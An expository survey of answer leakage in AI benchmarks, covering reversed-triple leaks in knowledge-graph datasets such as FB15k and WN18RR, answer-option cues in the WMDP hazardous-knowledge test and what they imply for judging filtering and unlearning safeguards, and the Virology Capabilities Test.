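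Some researchers knew about the leak and used the benchmarks anyway. *Modeling Relational Data with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2017), which introduced R-GCN, calls the reversed triples a "serious flaw" that turns much of the task into memorization. It reports results on the repaired FB15k-237 and includes Toutanova and Chen's baseline, but it also reports results on FB15k and WN18 because they were "still widely used". This is a reasonable choice for any one team, which needs older scores to compare its new model with, but it also adds another set of scores for the next team to match. Researchers who wanted to test on WordNet had no repaired version of WN18 until Dettmers and colleagues released WN18RR in 2017, because Toutanova and Chen had repaired only FB15k.

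The Inverse Model changed some people's methods but did not end the practice, which suggests that a lack of measurement was not the main cause. *Revisiting Simple Neural Networks for Learning Representations of Knowledge Graphs* (2017) cites the rule's scores as a reason not to rely on the two benchmarks alone. It tests on six datasets and measures the share of trivial reversed triples in each. Yet in 2020, Rossi and colleagues described FB15k as probably the most commonly used benchmark so far. *Knowledge Graph Completion Method Combined With Adaptive Enhanced Semantic Information* (2023) uses only FB15k and WN18 for its experiments, though its description of the data mentions that a simple inversion rule can get state-of-the-art results on them.

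Another response was to treat exploiting the leak as a skill worth testing. *LineaRE* (2020) acknowledges that many of FB15k's test triples follow from reversing another triple, and concludes that modeling inversion and composition (chaining facts together) is the key to the benchmark. This is partly right, because a model that can't learn that two relations are inverses is missing something basic. Dettmers and colleagues had already agreed that a good model should learn to reverse relations, but said that researchers who want to test this should design controlled datasets that make clear what a model has learned. On FB15k, a model that gets better only at reversal can raise its total score and appear to have improved at everything.

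### Building a shortcut baseline

The same approach works for any benchmark with a suspected leak:

1. Describe the leak as a specific route from the available data to the answer. "The test is too easy" is too vague to program. "The reverse of the test triple is in the training set" is specific enough.
2. Write the simplest method that uses this route and nothing else. It must learn any settings, such as which relations are inverses, without looking at the test answers.
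3. Make it guess at random whenever the route gives no answer, so that any score above chance comes from the leak.
4. Score it with the same test items, measures and treatment of ties as the serious models, and give it only the data that they had.
5. Run it again on a version of the test without the leak. Its score should collapse, as the Inverse Model's MRR did on FB15k-237, where it was 1.0.

This result is a lower bound on what a program can score by exploiting the leak, because a better-written baseline might score higher. Akrami and colleagues wrote a similar rule that paired relations if they overlapped by more than 80%. Its Hits@1 on FB15k was 71.6%, almost six points above the Inverse Model's. With Freebase's own list of reverse relations, they got 70.3%. Their rule scored higher than the list probably because it also caught near-duplicates that run in the opposite direction. A low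 score from a single baseline is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark is free of leaks, since the leak may take a different form or the program may be bad at exploiting it.

A high score also doesn't prove that a particular model used the leak. ConvE and the Inverse Model have almost the same MRR on FB15k, but ConvE ranks the right answer first less often and in the top ten far more often, so they can't be doing the same thing. A model can score 66 just by reversing facts, as the baseline does, but researchers have to look at individual test items to learn how a given model got that score.

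Akrami and colleagues split ConvE's FB15k results by redundancy. ConvE gained from the leak but did not depend on it entirely, since it still put the right answer in the top ten for 61.2% of the triples without a redundant counterpart. They also examined the test triples on which each of five later models beat TransE by Hits@1. Between 91% and 95% of these had reverse or duplicate triples in training, although triples with such counterparts make up at most 78% of the test set. The later models' gains over TransE in ranking the right answer first therefore came disproportionately from the leaked part of the benchmark.

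Rossi and colleagues found a similar pattern in paths, the chains of facts that connect two entities. For each test triple, they measured how strongly the paths between its entities pointed to the right relation. On FB15k and WN18, this measure correlated more closely with the models' success when it left out three-step paths and included only those of one or two steps. On the benchmarks without the reversal leak, leaving out three-step paths weakened the correlation. This suggests that the models relied on short paths where the leak provided them, but the evidence is only correlational. A more direct test is to remove the leaked triples, retrain the models and measure how far their scores fall.

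## The repaired benchmarks and the faults that remained

Toutanova and Chen had already built FB15k-237, a repaired version of FB15k, in 2015. Dettmers and colleagues built WN18RR, a repaired version of WN18, in 2017. Models score far lower on both than on the originals. But about a third of WN18RR's test answers still leak. YAGO3-10, a third benchmark that Dettmers and colleagues recommended as safe, leaks about half of its answers in a different way.

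| | FB15k | FB15k-237 | WN18 | WN18RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 1,345 | 237 | 18 | 11 |
| Training triples | 483,142 | 272,115 | 141,442 | 86,835 |
| Test triples | 59,071 | 20,466 | 5,000 | 3,134 |
| MRR of the Inverse Model, which only reverses facts | 66.0 | 1.0 | 96.3 | 35 |

As before, MRR is multiplied by 100 throughout.

### Building FB15k-237

Toutanova and Chen started with the 401 most frequent relations in FB15k. They compared the entity pairs that different relations connect, both in the same direction and with one relation reversed. If at least 97% of the pairs matched, they treated the relations as duplicates or inverses and kept only one from each set. This left 237 relations.

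Because a check on whole relations misses links between particular entities, Toutanova and Chen also deleted every validation and test triple whose two entities were directly linked in any way in the training set. They acknowledged that some of these links could be legitimate.

The repair blocked the shortcut it targeted. With a filter that discards candidates of the wrong type, the baseline that uses only direct links scored 79.1 on FB15k but 6.3 on FB15k-237, where it had no links left to use and was guessing among entities of the right type.

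A model could still take a cruder shortcut on FB15k-237 by giving the most common answers regardless of the entity in the query. Toutanova and Chen's entity-only baseline, which does this, scored 23.5, while the best embedding model in the paper scored 26.6. This isn't leakage, since a real program would also have information about which answers are common. But it means a model can score respectably without using any information about the person or film in the query.

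Later models still do best on queries where common answers help. In many-to-one relations such as nationality, many subjects share one object. Akrami and colleagues found that TuckER, one of the strongest embedding models of 2019, ranked the right object in its top ten for 88% of queries seeking the object in such relations on FB15k-237. For queries seeking the subject, such as "who is a citizen of the United States?", the figure was 22%.

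### What WN18RR kept

Dettmers and colleagues kept one relation from each of WN18's seven inverse pairs, which reduced the 18 relations to 11. The three symmetric relations, such as "similar to", had no partner to remove, so this left them unchanged. Dettmers and colleagues gave this as the reason the Inverse Model still scored 35.

Akrami and colleagues later found that 1,052 of WN18RR's test triples, or 33.6%, had their reverse in the training set. Toutanova and Chen's final step in building FB15k-237, which deleted test triples whose entities were directly linked in the training set, would have removed them. Consistent with this, *LineaRE* reports that a model can answer 34.7% of WN18RR's test triples by reversing a symmetric fact, but none of FB15k-237's.

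WN18RR also has questions that no model can reasonably answer. According to Rossi and colleagues, 212 entities in the test set never occur in the training set, which affects about 6.7% of the test triples. An embedding model learns nothing about these entities, so their vectors are little more than random numbers. These triples can't be among the leaked ones, because a reversed copy in the training set would contain the missing entity. So about 34% of the test triples can be answered by reversal, about 7% are close to impossible, and only the remaining 60% or so can measure anything else.

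### The 2020 re-evaluation

Akrami and colleagues ran nine embedding models on the original and repaired benchmarks, along with AMIE, a program that searches a graph for logical rules. They used publicly available code with its developers' settings. The table shows the MRR of six of the embedding models and AMIE. For DistMult and ComplEx, which they ran with more than one implementation, the table gives results from the implementation they ran on all four benchmarks.

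| Model | FB15k | FB15k-237 | WN18 | WN18RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 39.1 | 28.8 | 52.1 | 22.4 |
| DistMult | 42.3 | 23.8 | 75.9 | 37.1 |
| ComplEx | 51.6 | 24.9 | 90.2 | 39.8 |
| ConvE | 69.8 | 30.5 | 94.5 | 42.9 |
| RotatE | 79.1 | 33.7 | 95.0 | 47.6 |
| TuckER | 79.0 | 35.5 | 95.0 | 45.1 |
| AMIE | 79.7 | 30.8 | 94.0 | 35.7 |

Every score fell, and the best models' scores fell by half or more. AMIE's score fell as steeply as those of the embedding models, so the problem was not limited to embeddings. Akrami and colleagues concluded that link prediction was "a task without truly effective automated solution".

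These falls reflect more than the removal of the leak, because FB15k-237 also has 44% fewer training triples than FB15k, which leaves its models less to learn from. Rossi and colleagues point out that deleting triples breaks the chains of facts that a model could follow from one entity to another. They found that a significant share of the test triples in FB15k-237 and WN18RR have very little support from such chains. A model might therefore do better on a full graph than on these benchmarks, even without leaked answers.

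### ComplEx and TransE

The leak also affected which models looked best. ComplEx, a successor to DistMult that can tell the two directions of a relation apart, was well ahead of the older and simpler TransE on FB15k. Akrami and colleagues found the opposite order on FB15k-237. Two other teams trained both models as well:

| MRR | ComplEx, FB15k | TransE, FB15k | ComplEx, FB15k-237 | TransE, FB15k-237 |
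|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akrami and colleagues | 51.6 | 39.1 | 24.9 | 28.8 |
| *LineaRE* | 80.9 | 73.7 | 31.3 | 33.4 |
| Rossi and colleagues | 84.8 | 62.8 | 34.9 | 31.0 |

The order reverses in the first two studies but not in the third. Rossi and colleagues used a version of ComplEx with better protection against overfitting and much longer vectors, so the order on FB15k-237 seems to depend on the implementation and tuning. In all three studies, though, ComplEx lost most or all of its lead. Akrami and colleagues' summary makes the reversal look larger than it was, because it compares ComplEx's Hits@10 of 83.2% on FB15k with 42.3% on FB15k-237, and the two figures come from different implementations. The implementation that scored 42.3% on FB15k-237 scored 72.7% on FB15k.

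On WN18RR, TransE is still far behind, largely because of the symmetric relations. If both (h, r, t) and (t, r, h) are in the training set, TransE aims at

h + r ≈ t and t + r ≈ h

and both can hold only if r is close to zero. For the query (h, r, ?), the entity closest to h + r is then h itself, so TransE's first answer to "what is similar to *begin*?" is "begin". *LineaRE* reports that TransE's Hits@1 on WN18RR rises from 4.2% to 31.3% if the entity in the query is not allowed as an answer. Most of its apparent weakness by this measure came from one silly mistake that a single line of code can prevent.

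### Near-duplicate and Cartesian-product relations

Akrami and colleagues also looked for leaks that don't involve reversal. They called two relations near-duplicates if the entity pairs they share make up more than 80% of each. FB15k has 84 such pairs of relations, and another 67 that match when one relation is reversed. Most of the 84 are by-products of the joined relations that FB15k uses for facts with several participants. These joined relations appear in 80 of the 84 pairs.

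High overlap between two relations doesn't always make them redundant. Many people die in the town where they were born, so "place of birth" and "place of death" may share many pairs, but they are different facts. Someone has to decide whether a real graph that has one would normally be missing the other.

A Cartesian-product relation holds between every member of one set and every member of another. In Freebase, a city's climate record has an entry for each month, with details such as the average low temperature. FB15k drops the details and keeps only a link from the city to the month. A program is then tested on whether Tokyo has a climate in January, which is true of every city and every month. Another such relation links sports teams to positions, so a program may have to predict that an American football team has a quarterback.

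To find these relations, Akrami and colleagues divided the number of triples in a relation by the number of possible pairs:

fullness = triples / (different subjects × different objects)

Suppose a relation links 10 cities to 12 months and contains 100 of the 120 possible pairs. Its fullness is 100 / 120 = 0.83, which is above the threshold of 0.8, so a simple rule would predict the 20 missing pairs as well. In tests on nine relations, this rule beat TransE on five, lost on three and tied on one. One of its wins was on the relation that links video games to modes of play, where it got an MRR of 80, against 42 for TransE.

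FB15k has 142 of these relations, but they contain only 2.2% of its triples, so they have little effect on the total score. FB15k-237 still includes some of them because Toutanova and Chen did not look for them. TransE, ConvE and RotatE all score 98 on its city-and-month relation.

The rule also exposed a problem with the scoring. A benchmark counts a predicted triple as wrong if it is missing from the benchmark's data, even if it is true. One of the nine relations links dietary restrictions to compatible ingredients. The rule's MRR on this relation was 43 when Akrami and colleagues checked its predictions against FB15k, and 60 when they checked the same predictions against the whole of Freebase. Low scores on the repaired benchmarks may therefore be partly due to true triples missing from the data.

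### The leak in YAGO3-10

YAGO3-10 comes from YAGO3, a knowledge graph based on Wikipedia and WordNet. It has 123,182 entities, about three times as many as WN18RR, and most of its triples describe people. The Inverse Model's MRR on it was only 1, and Dettmers and colleagues recommended the dataset alongside FB15k-237 and WN18RR. Rossi and colleagues also took that low score as a sign that YAGO3-10 did not leak the way FB15k and WN18 did.

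Two of YAGO3-10's 37 relations, "is affiliated to" and "plays for", make up about 65% of the training triples, and they largely link the same athletes to the same teams. Of the pairs in "plays for", 87% are also in "is affiliated to", and 75% of those in "is affiliated to" are also in "plays for". Akrami and colleagues found that 2,561 of the 5,000 test triples had a duplicate in the training set. Both relations run from the player to the team, so a program that only looks for reversed facts can't find the overlap.

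Akrami and colleagues' simple rule, which looks for overlapping relations, ranked the right answer first for 51.6% of the test queries, compared with 46.2% for ConvE, the best embedding model. The researchers then made a cleaned version, YAGO3-10-DR, by removing "plays for" and the redundant triples of three symmetric relations. ConvE's MRR fell from 54.2 to 20.4. RotatE moved from fifth to first among the six embedding models, although only 2.4 points separated first from last in the new ranking.

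Anyone who plays for a team is affiliated to it, so this inference is arguably fair, but whoever maintains the graph could add those affiliations with a single rule, without a trained model. The reverse inference is less certain, because a person can be affiliated to a team without playing for it.

### Splitting a score into leaked and clean parts

Comparing an old benchmark with its repaired version mixes the effect of the leak with every other difference between them. Researchers can avoid this by scoring one model's leaked and clean test items separately, as Akrami and colleagues did for ConvE. MRR and Hits@k are both averages over the test items, so the total score is the weighted mean of the two parts:

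total = w × leaked score + (1 − w) × clean score

where w is the share of test items that leak.

On FB15k, ConvE's MRR was 73.4 on test triples with a redundant counterpart and 45.4 on the rest. Its total was 69.8, so

w = (69.8 − 45.4) / (73.4 − 45.4) = 0.87

and

0.87 × 73.4 + 0.13 × 45.4 = 63.9 + 5.9 = 69.8

The clean triples contribute less than 6 of the 69.8 points. If a new model scored 10 points higher on the clean triples alone, its total would rise by only 1.3 points. The same improvement on the redundant triples would add 8.7. Researchers who chose models by their FB15k score were therefore choosing them almost entirely by their performance on redundant triples.

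The 87% is higher than the share of test triples with a counterpart in the training set, which is at most 78%. The redundant group therefore seems to include triples whose counterpart is in the test set, where the model can't learn from it. If so, 73.4 probably understates how well ConvE does when the answer has leaked into the training set.

The same calculation works for the other two benchmarks. For YAGO3-10, Akrami and colleagues report RotatE's score on the two overlapping relations and on all the others. For WN18RR, they give Hits@10 for groups of relations. Two of the groups contain all three symmetric relations and only one other relation, so together they approximate the leaked part well.

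| | Share in leaked part | Score on leaked part | Score on the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvE on FB15k, MRR | 87% | 73.4 | 45.4 | 69.8 |
| RotatE on YAGO3-10, MRR | 63% | 61.2 | 30.4 | 49.9 |
| RotatE on WN18RR, Hits@10 | 37% | 95.9% | 34.3% | 57.3% |

RotatE's 57.3% on WN18RR is an average of a nearly perfect score on one part of the benchmark and a poor score on the other. A reader who sees only the total can't tell RotatE apart from a model that scores a little over half on both parts.

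This method depends on someone identifying the leaked items. Akrami and colleagues could do this for FB15k because Freebase lists its reverse relations and near-duplicates are easy to count. If they had overlooked another kind of leak, its triples would be in the "clean" group and would inflate that group's score too.

### Where the repairs went too far

Toutanova and Chen's final filter removed fair questions, such as predicting where someone works from the city they live in, along with leaked ones. ConvE's scores give a rough idea of the effect. The model got 45.4 on the clean triples of FB15k, and 30.5 on FB15k-237. The clean triples may still have direct links that are neither reversals nor near-duplicates. Some of the 15-point difference must come from FB15k-237's smaller training set and different mix of relations.

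The filter also created an artificial pattern. In FB15k-237, the right answer is never an entity that the training set links directly to the entity in the query, so a program could rule out all such entities without losing a right answer. In a real graph, directly linked entities would often be the best candidates.

Symmetric relations are affected most. If a test triple in FB15k-237 links A to B, the training set can't contain the same relation from B to A, even where a real graph might have recorded only one direction. Rossi and colleagues found that all of their embedding models did very badly on the symmetric relations in FB15k-237, while most handled those in WN18RR easily. Neither result is much evidence of how well a model understands symmetry, because FB15k-237 has removed every case where symmetry would help, and in WN18RR the answer is usually in the training set.

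Toutanova and Chen's paper also has an example of direct links that are not leaks. They collected web sentences that mention two entities together, such as one calling Barack Obama the president of the United States, and added the wording to the training graph as a new kind of link. About 23% of the test pairs had such a link. On those pairs, their baseline, which uses direct links and entity features, improved from an MRR of 19.3 to 39.6. This gain is legitimate because a program that fills gaps in a real knowledge graph could read the same sentences.

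### Tied scores

Repairing the data doesn't help if the scoring program is faulty, as it was in the original code for ConvKB and CapsE, which handled ties leniently. Rossi and colleagues scored both models under that lenient rule and under one that gives the right answer the average rank of the tied group:

| | Lenient rule | Average rule |
|---|---|---|
| ConvKB on FB15k-237, MRR | 40.7 | 23.0 |
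| CapsE on FB15k-237, MRR | 52.6 | 16.0 |
| CapsE on YAGO3-10, Hits@1 | 100% | 0% |

TuckER, the best of the other models in the study, scored 35.2 on FB15k-237. CapsE would have scored far higher under the lenient rule, but under the average rule it was the worst of the 16 embedding models. On YAGO3-10, CapsE gave so many entities the same score that its result depended entirely on the rule.

The ties come mainly from the rectified linear unit, a common component of neural networks that turns every negative number into zero. Candidates with different negative values therefore get the same score. Rossi and colleagues replaced this component in CapsE with a version that shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. On FB15k-237 the two rules then gave almost the same MRR, 20.1 and 19.9.

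This fault does not involve leaked test answers, so none of the dataset repairs would have fixed it. Its shortcut baseline would be a program that gives every entity the same score.

### Should models learn to reverse relations?

*LineaRE* takes the view that reversing relations is a skill worth testing, and there is a case for this. Real graphs sometimes store a fact in only one direction, for instance because two teams collected the data separately. Akrami and colleagues accept that predicting the missing direction can be worthwhile in such cases.

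There is also evidence that handling inverse relations well makes a model better. In *Bringing Light Into the Dark*, Ali, Berrendorf and colleagues (2020) re-implemented 21 embedding models and compared them in several thousand experiments. They concluded that a model's performance depends on the combination of its architecture, its training method, its loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and whether it explicitly models inverse relations. To model inverse relations, the training program usually adds a reversed copy of every training triple under a new relation name. This technique uses only training data, so it reveals no test answers, and it can be used even on a benchmark with no inverse pairs.

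FB15k tests this one skill far too often. Once a model learns that "directed by" and "director of" are inverses, it can answer every leaked question about either relation. About 800 of the relations in FB15k's test set belong to reverse pairs, so a model has roughly 400 such facts to learn. The 41,529 test triples that leak through reversal therefore test each fact about 100 times on average.

Dettmers and colleagues, who wanted controlled datasets for such skills, used one called Countries, which tests composition (chaining facts together). It has 272 entities (countries, subregions and regions) and only two relations, "located in" and "neighbour of". A model has to predict which region a country is in, and the three versions of the task remove progressively more of the evidence:

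1. The country is in a subregion, and the subregion is in the region.
2. The country has a neighbour, and the neighbour is in the region.
3. The country has a neighbour, the neighbour is in a subregion, and the subregion is in the region.

On a scale where 1 is perfect, DistMult scored 1.00, 0.72 and 0.52 on the three versions, and ConvE scored 1.00, 0.99 and 0.86. These scores show where DistMult's performance begins to fall, which a single score on FB15k or FB15k-237 could not show. A similar test for inversion could give a model both directions of a relation for most entities and only one direction for the rest, and report the score separately from other results.

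## Hazardous-biology questions that can be answered without reading them

The knowledge-graph benchmarks leaked answers through their training data. A multiple-choice test can also leak answers through the wording of its options, as happened with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of questions about knowledge that could help someone develop a biological, chemical or cyber weapon.

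### What WMDP is for

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced the test in *The WMDP Benchmark*. In the published version, it has 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on hacking and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, and the project cost more than $200,000. The first release had 1,520 biology questions. The team later removed some because they had too little potential for misuse, according to release notes mirrored on Ecosyste.ms.

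A public test can't contain instructions for making weapons, so WMDP's questions cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive and used them as a private check. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable proxy for the sensitive ones.

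Researchers mostly use WMDP to check whether they have removed hazardous knowledge from a model. They can filter documents on dangerous topics out of the training data, or they can use unlearning, which alters a model after training. Li and colleagues' own unlearning method cut the biology score of a small model, Zephyr-7B, from 65.5% to 29.3%, where random guessing gives 25%. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

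Some developers also report WMDP as a test of dangerous capability. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives a biology score of 90.0%.

### Three models that saw only the options

For *Deep Ignorance*, a study of data filtering, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. They needed to know how much of a WMDP score came from knowledge, so they audited the benchmark's biology questions. They found that always picking the longest option gets 46% of them right.

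They then showed three larger models the four options for each question, but not the question. Llama 3.3 picked the right option 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 50.1%. The method came from *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), in which models that saw only the options significantly beat a majority baseline in 11 of 12 comparisons. That paper recommends reporting options-only scores alongside ordinary ones.

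Options can give away the answer in several ways. The simplest is length, because a writer who wants the right option to be strictly correct may add details and qualifications to it and take less trouble over the wrong ones. The wrong options may also differ in style if they come from a different source. *Artifacts or Abduction* reports its highest options-only score, 58.5%, on the only dataset in which people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones.

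A model can also use what it knows about biology. One of the WMDP questions that all three models got right is about the function of a viral enzyme. The right option is the longest of the four, but it is also the only true statement, so a model that knows what the enzyme does could pick it without seeing the question. This is hardly a shortcut, because it requires some of the knowledge that the test is meant to measure.

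One model's right answers are a poor guide to which questions leak, because a quarter of random guesses are right. Suppose that Llama 3.3 either had a reliable cue or guessed at random. To score 54.7%, it would need a cue on about 40% of the questions, and about 190 of its 696 right answers would be luck. O'Brien and colleagues therefore classed a question as a shortcut question only if all three models got it right. If the models were all guessing at random, the expected number would be

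1,273 × (1/4)³ ≈ 20

and the actual number was 405, or 31.81% of the questions. A stricter comparison gives each model its real score but assumes that the three succeed independently:

1,273 × 0.547 × 0.514 × 0.501 ≈ 179

The actual number is more than twice that, so the models tended to answer the same questions correctly. One would expect this if the answer options for those questions contained something all three could use.

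The other 868 questions form what O'Brien and colleagues call the robust subset. It probably still contains some cues, because a question stays in if even one of the three models missed it. The published scores imply that the models averaged about 30% on this subset without seeing the questions. Random guessing would average about 24%, slightly less than a quarter because the selection removes every question on which all three guesses were right.

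The options-only scores might instead come from memorisation, since WMDP is public and its questions could have been in the models' training data. O'Brien and colleagues included Llama 3.3 to guard against this, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out. Llama 3.3 had the highest options-only score of the three models.

The options-only test is a shortcut baseline, like the Inverse Model, which only reversed stored facts. But the Inverse Model got its answers from the training data, whereas the cues in WMDP are in the test itself. A developer can't remove them by cleaning the training data, and a model can use them without having seen WMDP. The closest equivalent to the Inverse Model is the longest-option rule, which uses no biology. The three language models had learned a lot of biology, so their scores reflect both wording cues and knowledge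 of the subject.

### What the cues did to the results on filtering

O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed every training document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, most of them technical terms from biology. The weak filter did the same for the main phase of training, but in the final phase it used a second program to keep flagged documents that were probably harmless. The table shows the share of questions each model got right when it saw the questions and the options as usual.

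| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

(The strong filter's scores on the two subsets imply a total of 39.3%, slightly below the published 39.9%.)

The model's score of 39.9% is above the 25% expected from guessing but below the 46% that the longest-option rule gets, so the score alone is not evidence that the strong filter left any hazardous knowledge in the model. The shortcut questions make up less than a third of the test but account for more than half of the model's margin over chance. On the robust questions, the margin is about 10 points.

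Cues can therefore make a safeguard look weaker than it is. A developer might abandon a filter that works, or delete much more scientific text than necessary.

The same table shows that the strong filter lowered the score on the shortcut questions by 24 points, but the score on the robust questions by only 8.5. If the models had been answering the shortcut questions from wording alone, removing biology from their training data should have made little difference. Many of these questions probably test knowledge as well, so by discarding them O'Brien and colleagues discarded some of the evidence that their filter worked.

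The cues clearly affect estimates of how much knowledge remains, but they have less effect on estimates of the proportion a filter removed. The strong filter removed 46% of the unfiltered model's margin over chance on the full test and 47% on the robust subset. For the weak filter, the figures are 42% and 51%.

Another experiment in the study shows that multiple-choice scores can be misleading. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on documents written to contain false biology, expecting the models' scores to fall. The scores often rose instead. The researchers suspect that the documents, although they taught no correct facts, made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit cues in the answer options.

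A filtered model could also score lower than its knowledge warrants if the filter had removed the examples that teach models how to answer multiple-choice questions. To check this, the team gave a filtered and an unfiltered model extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both improved by only about two points on the robust subset, so lack of practice doesn't explain the gap between their scores.

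Cues matter much less for the strongest models. Grok 4.6 scored 90.0% overall. If it answered the same 1,273 questions, it must have got at least 85% of the others right even if it got all 405 shortcut questions right. Cues in the options can't explain that accuracy, though memorised test questions could.

Researchers have only partly adopted the robust subset. *Bergson* (2026), which presents software for tracing a model's abilities back to its training data, uses the subset. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), a study of unlearning, describes its measure only as accuracy on about 1,270 biology questions.

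### Taking away the options

O'Brien and colleagues also built a version of the test in which the model never sees the options side by side. The model receives the question alone, and a program calculates how likely the model would be to write each of the four answers. Long answers are less likely simply because they contain more words, so the program corrects for length:

score(answer) = log P(answer | question) / length of answer

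The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. This version has 1,076 questions. It leaves out the other 197 because they make sense only when the options are shown (for instance, when one option is "both A and C").

The filtered models scored at about chance on this version. One explanation is that they had no hazardous knowledge left, and had beaten chance on the robust subset by comparing the options. Another is that the new version is harder, so a model with partial knowledge of a fact may pick the right answer from a list but not rank it first when the options aren't presented together. The new version is closer to real misuse, since a person seeking dangerous information doesn't usually have four candidate answers, but models still only rank prepared answers. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), a study of another way to control hazardous biology knowledge, goes further by having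 models write their answers as sentences in some experiments.

The question format also affects which safeguard looks better. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which alters a trained model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous text. Circuit breaking did better on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better on the version without answer options.

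A model that had lost only its hazardous facts should still be able to notice when one option is longer or more detailed than the rest, and so score above 25%. Zephyr-7B's low score of 29.3% after unlearning may therefore be a sign of broader damage. Two other results fit this explanation. Its score on MMLU's ordinary virology questions fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, and O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking made models worse at answering biology questions even when the prompt contained the answer.

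Researchers can avoid answer options by measuring how well a model predicts text on the subject, as *DETER* (2026) does for medical papers. By that measure, a filtered model with about a billion parameters caught up with an unfiltered one after further training on only 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of medical text. O'Brien and colleagues, using WMDP questions, report that their larger models substantially resisted further training on about 300 million tokens. The two studies differ in their models and subjects, so these numbers aren't directly comparable. Measuring text prediction may also allow shortcuts, because a model can get better at predicting medical text by picking up its vocabulary and style without learning many facts.

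### When recall is the hazard

Memorised answers spoil a test of reasoning but may not spoil a test of hazardous knowledge, because an attacker can do the same harm with a dangerous fact whether the model worked it out or remembered it from a paper. Li and colleagues warn that memorised facts may be over-represented in WMDP's biology questions, because many of the questions came from open-access papers that were probably also in the models' training data. They count this as a limitation because the test can't distinguish memorisation from understanding, but it may matter little to a developer who wants to know what a model could reveal.

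This argument works only if the model has stored the fact and can produce it when someone asks in their own words. A model that has only stored a WMDP question with its answer might not be able to. WMDP had been public for almost two years by January 2026, when Grok 4.6's pretraining data ends, so the model's 90.0% score could reflect memorised questions as well as memorised facts. The argument also doesn't apply to answers guessed from cues in the options, because a model's ability to pick the longest option gives an attacker no information.

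The fact must also be useful to someone who could not easily have found it elsewhere. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some WMDP material is readily available online. Chan and colleagues cite two early trials in which access to a language model made little difference. In an OpenAI study of 100 people, GPT-4 gave at most a small and statistically insignificant improvement over the internet alone, and a RAND exercise found no significant difference in the viability of attack plans. Both trials tested older models. By contrast, AI help made novices about four times as accurate in the 2026 study, but the tasks involved analysis as well as recall, so the study doesn't show what recall contributes by itself.

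Li and colleagues give two reasons to test models for knowledge even if materials and equipment are the main obstacles to an attack. First, some knowledge helps people get around those obstacles, such as knowing the weaknesses in checks on synthetic DNA orders. Second, automated laboratories and outsourcing may reduce the obstacles, which would make knowledge more important.

Even useful facts are not enough to make a weapon. Li and colleagues note that a model with a high score may be unable to combine its knowledge into the necessary sequence of steps, but a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, agree that low scores on such benchmarks are reassuring and high scores are ambiguous. They compare many WMDP questions to a science quiz and consider tests of laboratory troubleshooting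 more informative. xAI treats WMDP as one of several safety tests, and concluded that Grok 4.6 was below its thresholds for dual-use knowledge despite its 90.0% score.

A low score is reassuring only about what the model can do without outside information. O'Brien and colleagues used another AI model to help write 1,000 further questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Their filtered models did well on these questions when the prompt included the abstract. A filtered model with a search tool might therefore find and use the facts that the filter kept out of its training. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could find those facts without the model. That is true if the person can understand the papers, but a novice might still need the model to explain them.

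## Laboratory troubleshooting tests written from unpublished experience

Many WMDP questions came from published papers, so a model may have read the answers in training. Test writers can try to avoid this by asking about what experts have learned in the laboratory but never written up. This know-how, often called tacit knowledge, includes recognising healthy cells by eye or knowing which small mistake usually ruins a procedure. Most of these tests use troubleshooting questions about experiments that went wrong.

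### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, introduced the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. The test has 322 questions on the "fundamental, tacit, and visual knowledge" that practical work in a virology laboratory requires. The questions focus on methods with both peaceful and harmful uses, and leave out overtly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts 279 questions, of which 172 require an image, and states that virology experts developed and reviewed them. Textbooks cover much fundamental knowledge, so probably only part of the test depends on unpublished experience.

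Unlike WMDP, the VCT is not public. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used it with seven other benchmarks in a study of novices, and gave each benchmark a code name to make cheating harder. A few participants found questions online, but only from LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, the two benchmarks the researchers describe as publicly released. AI developers do have access to the VCT. Anthropic, quoted in TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, describes it as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum", an industry body.

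The multiple-response format that Zhang and colleagues describe makes guessing much harder than on WMDP. Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and a model must select all the true ones and no others. With n statements, a random guess succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is 6% for four statements and 0.1% for ten. Always picking the longest option doesn't work either, because the number of true statements varies.

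For the human baseline, experts answered questions they had not seen before. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. Chan et al. report that virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8%. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists on such questions.

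All-or-nothing scoring makes this gap look larger than it may be. Suppose that every question has five statements and that a test-taker judges each one correctly with the same independent probability p. The score is then p⁵, and

0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22 and 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44

so a model could double the experts' score by judging 85% of the statements correctly instead of 74%.

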